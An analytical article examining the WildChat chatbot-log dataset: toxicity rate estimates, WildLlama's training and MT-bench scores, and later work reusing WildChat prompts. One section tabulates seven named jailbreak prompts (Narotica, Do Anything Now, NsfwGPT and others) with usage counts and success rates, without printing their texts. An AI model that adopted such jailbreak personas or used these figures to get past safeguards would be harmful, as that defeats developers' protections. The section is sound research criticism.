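The overlap between the two tools gives another rough estimate, using the method ecologists use to estimate animal populations from recaptures. Detoxify flagged 62% of the user messages that Moderation flagged. If it also flagged 62% of all toxic messages, the total would be $8.12\% / 0.62 \approx 13\%$. This assumes that every flag is correct and that one tool's misses are unrelated to the other's. False alarms would make the estimate too high, while it would be too low if both tools tend to miss the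 same politely worded requests, which seems likely. So 10.46% may be an undercount, but these data can't show by how much.

The unit of counting also causes confusion. A conversation usually counts as toxic if any message in it is flagged, so rates per conversation are higher than rates per turn. In ShareChat, Moderation flagged about 3% of turns but at least one message in 9.4% of conversations.

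The same difference explains why Gupta and colleagues report that 17% of WildChat's English conversations were toxic. They counted a conversation as toxic if either tool flagged any turn. The equivalent figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M is 5%, or 54,427 conversations, but Zheng and colleagues used only Moderation. Comparing 17% with 5% makes WildChat look more than three times as toxic, but the user turns that Moderation flagged in both datasets suggest it is twice as toxic.

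The rate per conversation is higher still in the later release, at 33%. *WildChat-4.8M-Full* (2025), the restricted version that includes toxic material, has 4,743,336 conversations, and the public version leaves out 1.54 million of them because they were flagged. The same calculation gives 19% for the first release. Even the restricted version leaves out 60,854 conversations that Moderation had flagged for sexual content involving minors. The rise from 19% to 33% is not good evidence of a change in what people wanted from chatbots, because the later data contain so much automated traffic and such long pasted prompts.

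### The seven jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak prompt is text written to make a chatbot produce what its developer trained it to refuse. People share these prompts on social media, and WildChat found many exact copies in its logs. For the seven most prominent, it reports how often each appeared, how many IP addresses it came from and how often it worked. The table adds the number of uses per address and the totals.

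| Prompt | Occurrences | Users (IP addresses) | Uses per user | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 61.82% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 15.83% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68.34% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 65.91% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 60.78% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38.42% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71.16% |
| All seven | 9,845 | at most 1,297 | at least 7.6 | about 52% |

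The total of 1,297 users is a maximum because one person could have tried several of the prompts. It equals only 0.6% of the IP addresses in the final release, but the counts almost certainly cover only the draft's smaller collection, because the table is identical in the draft. If each occurrence was in a different conversation, the seven prompts appeared in 1.5% of the draft's conversations. Lin and colleagues marked a similar share of prompts, 1.78%, as jailbreak attempts by hand, but they counted every kind of attempt, not just seven well-known texts.

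In the draft's abstract, Zhao and colleagues claimed that jailbreak attempts with prompts from online platforms accounted for most of the potentially unsafe use and succeeded more than 70% of the time. Their own table doesn't support either claim. Only JailMommy, the least used of the seven prompts, has a success rate above 70%. The seven prompts occurred 9,845 times in total, equivalent to about 5.5% of the roughly 178,000 user turns that at least one tool flagged in the draft. For jailbreak attempts to account for half of those turns, each use of a prompt would have to account for about nine flagged turns, unless other jailbreak prompts were far more common than these seven. The final paper's abstract leaves out both claims.

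The success rates are hard to interpret. An attempt counted as a success if either Detoxify or Moderation flagged the chatbot's reply, so a reply with harmless swearing could count as a success, while dangerous advice in neutral words would count as a failure. The tools also flagged 7.77% of all replies in the draft, so the 15.83% for Do Anything Now is only about twice the overall rate.

The measure probably favours prompts that aim at sexual content, because both tools are built to detect it. NsfwGPT and EroticaChan are named for that aim, and both have success rates above 65%. The name Do Anything Now suggests no particular subject, so the prompt may sometimes have worked without producing a reply that either tool would flag. It also had the most users, and OpenAI may have trained its models to resist it. The paper's figures can't separate these explanations.

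The success rate per occurrence is probably higher than a newcomer's chance of succeeding on the first try, because people are more likely to keep using a prompt that works for them. Narotica makes up 40% of all occurrences but came from only 211 addresses, so a few persistent users could have had a large effect on its rate.

The paper also doesn't split the success rates by model, and results from LMSYS-Chat-1M suggest that they could differ. In that dataset, GPT-3.5 had 54% as many conversations with a reply flagged by Moderation as with a flagged user message, and GPT-4 had 30%. But when Zheng and colleagues gave several models the same 50 jailbreak conversations, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced flagged replies 34% of the time, so the gap in the logs may have come from what people asked each model. On the same test, the rate was 16% for Llama-2-13B-chat and 74% for Alpaca-13B, a model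 without safety training.

The WildChat paper also doesn't separate attempts before the June update from those after it. If the update made the chatbot more cautious, as the authors believe, the same prompts should have worked less often from July onwards. The overall success rate of 52% could then be too low for spring 2023 and too high for the autumn.

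## How good was WildLlama, the model trained on the conversations?

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether WildChat was useful for training a chatbot. After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. Developers turn it into a chatbot through instruction tuning, further training on example requests and answers. To make WildLlama, Zhao and colleagues instruction-tuned Llama-2 7B, the model from their coverage test, on WildChat conversations.

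The researchers trained WildLlama on conversations collected up to 16 July 2023, roughly the first three months of data. They trained for three epochs, or passes through the data, with a batch of 128 conversations per step. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, was $2 \times 10^{-5}$. They split any conversation longer than 2,048 tokens. An average WildChat turn has about 600 tokens, so about three turns fit within that limit.

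Zhao and colleagues trained WildLlama with the code and settings used for Vicuna, a chatbot that the team behind LMSYS-Chat-1M had made by training Llama models on ShareGPT conversations. Any difference between the two models' scores should therefore come mainly from their data, rather than from training time or learning rate. But the datasets may differ in size as well as content, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how many conversations they had by mid-July.

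### Scores on MT-bench

The main test was MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions spread evenly across writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science and the humanities. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the test, reports that GPT-4's preferences matched those of human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

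| Model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.96 | 9.03 | 8.99 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.06 | 7.81 | 7.94 |
| WildLlama | 6.80 | 5.90 | 6.35 |
| Llama-2 Chat | 6.41 | 6.12 | 6.26 |
| Vicuna | 6.68 | 5.57 | 6.13 |

Llama-2 Chat is Meta's chatbot version of Llama-2. The last three models in the table all have seven billion parameters, and WildLlama has the highest average of the three. It still scores far below the two OpenAI models that generated the replies in its training data.

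WildLlama's lead over Llama-2 Chat comes entirely from the first turn, where it scores 0.39 points higher, since it scores 0.22 points lower on the second. Vicuna's score falls more between turns than WildLlama's (1.11 points versus 0.90), although Vicuna was trained on ShareGPT, which has more turns per conversation than WildChat. Longer training conversations are evidently not enough to make a model good at follow-up questions.

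Zhao and colleagues report that WildLlama did best in roleplay and coding and worst in extraction, which means pulling specified facts out of a text. The roleplay result fits the large amount of fiction in the dataset. But each MT-bench category has only ten questions, so one or two bad answers could change the ranking. MT-bench doesn't test safety, so these scores don't measure what WildLlama learned from the toxic conversations in its training data.

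### Head-to-head comparisons

GPT-4 can also read two models' answers side by side and choose the better one. Zhao and colleagues' draft gives these results:

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildLlama against Vicuna | 30.94% | 49.06% | 20.00% |
| WildLlama against Llama-2 Chat | 12.50% | 48.13% | 39.37% |
| Vicuna against Llama-2 Chat | 10.00% | 44.38% | 45.62% |

The 80 questions had two turns each, which gave 160 pairs of answers to compare. WildLlama won 20 of these comparisons against Llama-2 Chat and lost 63, even though its average score was higher.

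Both results can be right, because a few large differences can shift an average while barely changing a win count. WildLlama's lead of 0.09 points adds up to about 14 points over 160 answers. Two answers on which WildLlama scored 8 and Llama-2 Chat scored 1 would be enough to make up that total. With a few more such failures, Llama-2 Chat could be slightly better on most questions and still have the lower average.

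In the MT-bench paper, Zheng and colleagues warn that grading answers one at a time can miss subtle differences that a direct comparison would catch. For example, GPT-4 might give two good answers an 8 each but rate one higher when it compares them directly.

In direct comparisons, GPT-4 tends to favour the answer it reads first. The MT-bench paper corrects for this by asking GPT-4 twice, with the order swapped, and counting a tie if the verdict changes. On pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. If Zhao and colleagues followed the same procedure, many of their ties may be changed verdicts. The wins and losses would then be more trustworthy, since each required GPT-4 to choose the same answer twice.

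A split of 63 to 20 is also very unlikely to be luck, so GPT-4's judgments clearly favored Llama-2 Chat on these questions. If the models were equally good and the comparisons independent, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 tries.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the reason is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they prefer. Llama-2 Chat had this training, while WildLlama and Vicuna did not. Vicuna's losses to Llama-2 Chat fit that explanation, but Meta also trained Llama-2 Chat on its own instruction data, which could explain the difference instead. Applying RLHF to WildLlama and repeating the comparison would have been a direct test.

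### How secure was the lead?

Zhao and colleagues wrote in the draft's introduction that training on the raw dataset was enough to beat state-of-the-art open chatbots. The final *WildChat* paper calls the result only a strong chatbot. The change makes sense given the scores, since WildLlama led Llama-2 Chat by just 0.09 points and Vicuna by 0.22, and the authors gave no error bars.

Zheng and colleagues appear to have tested the same two baselines for their LMSYS-Chat-1M paper. They measured 6.27 for Llama-2 Chat and 6.17 for Vicuna, both within 0.04 points of the WildChat paper's scores. If the two teams generated and graded the answers separately, repeating the test changes the average score very little.

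The choice of questions is a larger source of uncertainty. Suppose the difference between two models' scores varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 2 points, which seems plausible on a scale of 1 to 10. The standard error of the average difference is then

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{160}} \approx 0.16.$$

On that assumption, WildLlama's lead is about half a standard error over Llama-2 Chat and about 1.4 standard errors over Vicuna, and neither lead would be convincing by itself.

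The head-to-head result also gives some support for WildLlama's lead over Vicuna. WildLlama won about 50 comparisons and lost 32, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. So WildLlama was probably a little better than Vicuna, but its higher average is weak evidence that it was better than Llama-2 Chat.

The LMSYS-Chat-1M team also trained Llama-2 7B on its own conversations, which helps to show how much the choice of data mattered:

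| Model | Training data | Tokens | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | No instruction tuning | none | 3.95 |
| Upvote-7B | 39,000 conversations with open models, chosen by user votes | 19 million | 5.86 |
| HighQuality-7B | 45,000 conversations with OpenAI and Anthropic models | 33 million | 6.03 |
| Vicuna | ShareGPT | 370 million | 6.17 |

Instruction tuning on any of these datasets adds about two points, and the choice of dataset changes the score by at most 0.31. HighQuality-7B got 94% of Vicuna's improvement with 9% as many tokens. Zheng and colleagues warn that their conversations may include some of the MT-bench questions, which would inflate the scores of the two models trained on those conversations. Even so, most of the benefit seems to come from a fairly small amount of data.

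Zhao and colleagues themselves had doubts about whether instruction tuning needs so much data. They cite LIMA, a 2023 paper by Chunting Zhou and colleagues, who argue that a language model gains most of its abilities before instruction tuning, so a small number of carefully chosen examples might be enough to turn it into a good chatbot. Zhao and colleagues respond that WildChat's strength is its coverage of real requests, including toxic ones that a chatbot has to handle. But they didn't train WildLlama on smaller samples, so their results can't show how much of the data it needed.

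### The released models

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) released WildLlama in two versions. One learned to predict only the chatbot's replies. The other also learned to predict what users type, so it can write a user's opening request or continue a conversation as the user. This could help in testing other chatbots with simulated users. But in its *Model Card for WildLlama-7b-user-assistant*, AI2 warns that this second version writes worse replies and recommends the first to anyone who wants the best replies.

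The model card advises against any high-impact or human-facing use. On the project's page, the Allen Institute for AI says WildLlama may have inherited biases from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and that people shouldn't use it for practical advice.

### Prompts and replies

WildLlama's scores are now of historical interest, but researchers still train models on WildChat's prompts. In the LMSYS-Chat-1M paper, Zheng and colleagues had suggested selecting good prompts from their logs and having a better model answer them. Feuer and Hegde (2025) did this with WildChat in *WILDCHAT-50M*. They kept the users' messages and generated new replies with more than 50 open models, which took an estimated 10,000 hours of computing on H100 graphics chips.

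One drawback is that users wrote their later messages in response to the original replies. A user's complaint about a mistake may make no sense after a new reply that doesn't contain the mistake.

To measure the effect of the replies, Feuer and Hegde trained Llama-3.1 8B on six sets of 250,000 conversations, each with replies written by a different model. The average MT-bench scores ranged from 6.03 to 6.86. These scores aren't comparable with WildLlama's, because the base model was newer and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

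The effect was larger on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers, adjusted for length. The model scored 41% when trained on replies from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and 13% when trained on replies from Command R+, a larger model. Scores on MMLU Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, stayed between 0.29 and 0.33. Better replies therefore seem to have improved the way the model answered more than its knowledge. Feuer and Hegde reached a similar conclusion and found that the trained models closely copied the formatting of the models that wrote the replies, including the amount of bold text.

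They also trained on different amounts of data: 100,000, 250,000 and 500,000 conversations. The benefit of more data tapered off fairly early with the original GPT replies but continued to grow with replies from three other models. The later gains were small, though. With replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, doubling the data from 250,000 to 500,000 conversations raised the average benchmark score from 0.36 to 0.37. This supports the doubt Zhao and colleagues took from LIMA about the value of more data, even with newer replies.

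Feuer and Hegde then built a training mix called Re-Wild. About two thirds of it is WildChat prompts with Qwen2.5-72B's replies, and the rest is exam questions and algebra problems. Llama-3.1 8B did better on average across nine benchmarks when they trained it on Re-Wild than when they trained it on the instruction-tuning data for Tulu 3, a set of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Re-Wild has only 40% as many examples as the Tulu 3 data.

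So WildChat's prompts were still useful after better replies became available. This doesn't show that they were better than other prompts, because Re-Wild differs from Tulu 3's data in both prompts and replies, and the experiment with six models showed that replies alone can make a large difference.

There is also evidence that real prompts may not be necessary. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-Instruct write the prompts as well as the replies. They gave it only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and it continued with a plausible request, much as the user-predicting version of WildLlama does. They trained Llama-3 8B separately on this synthetic data and on several public datasets, including WildChat and ShareGPT. The model trained on the synthetic data did best. Yejin Choi and Yuntian Deng co-wrote both the WildChat and *Magpie* papers.

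Again, both the prompts and the replies differed. Magpie's replies came from a newer model than most of WildChat's, and from the same family as the model that Xu and colleagues were training. The shared family may have helped, since Feuer and Hegde found in a small set of experiments that models learn better from replies written by models in their own family. Re-Wild later beat a model trained on Magpie data, but Re-Wild's replies came from Qwen2.5-72B. A fair test of the prompts would have one model answer both WildChat's and Magpie's, then train identical models on the two sets, with the same number of examples in each.
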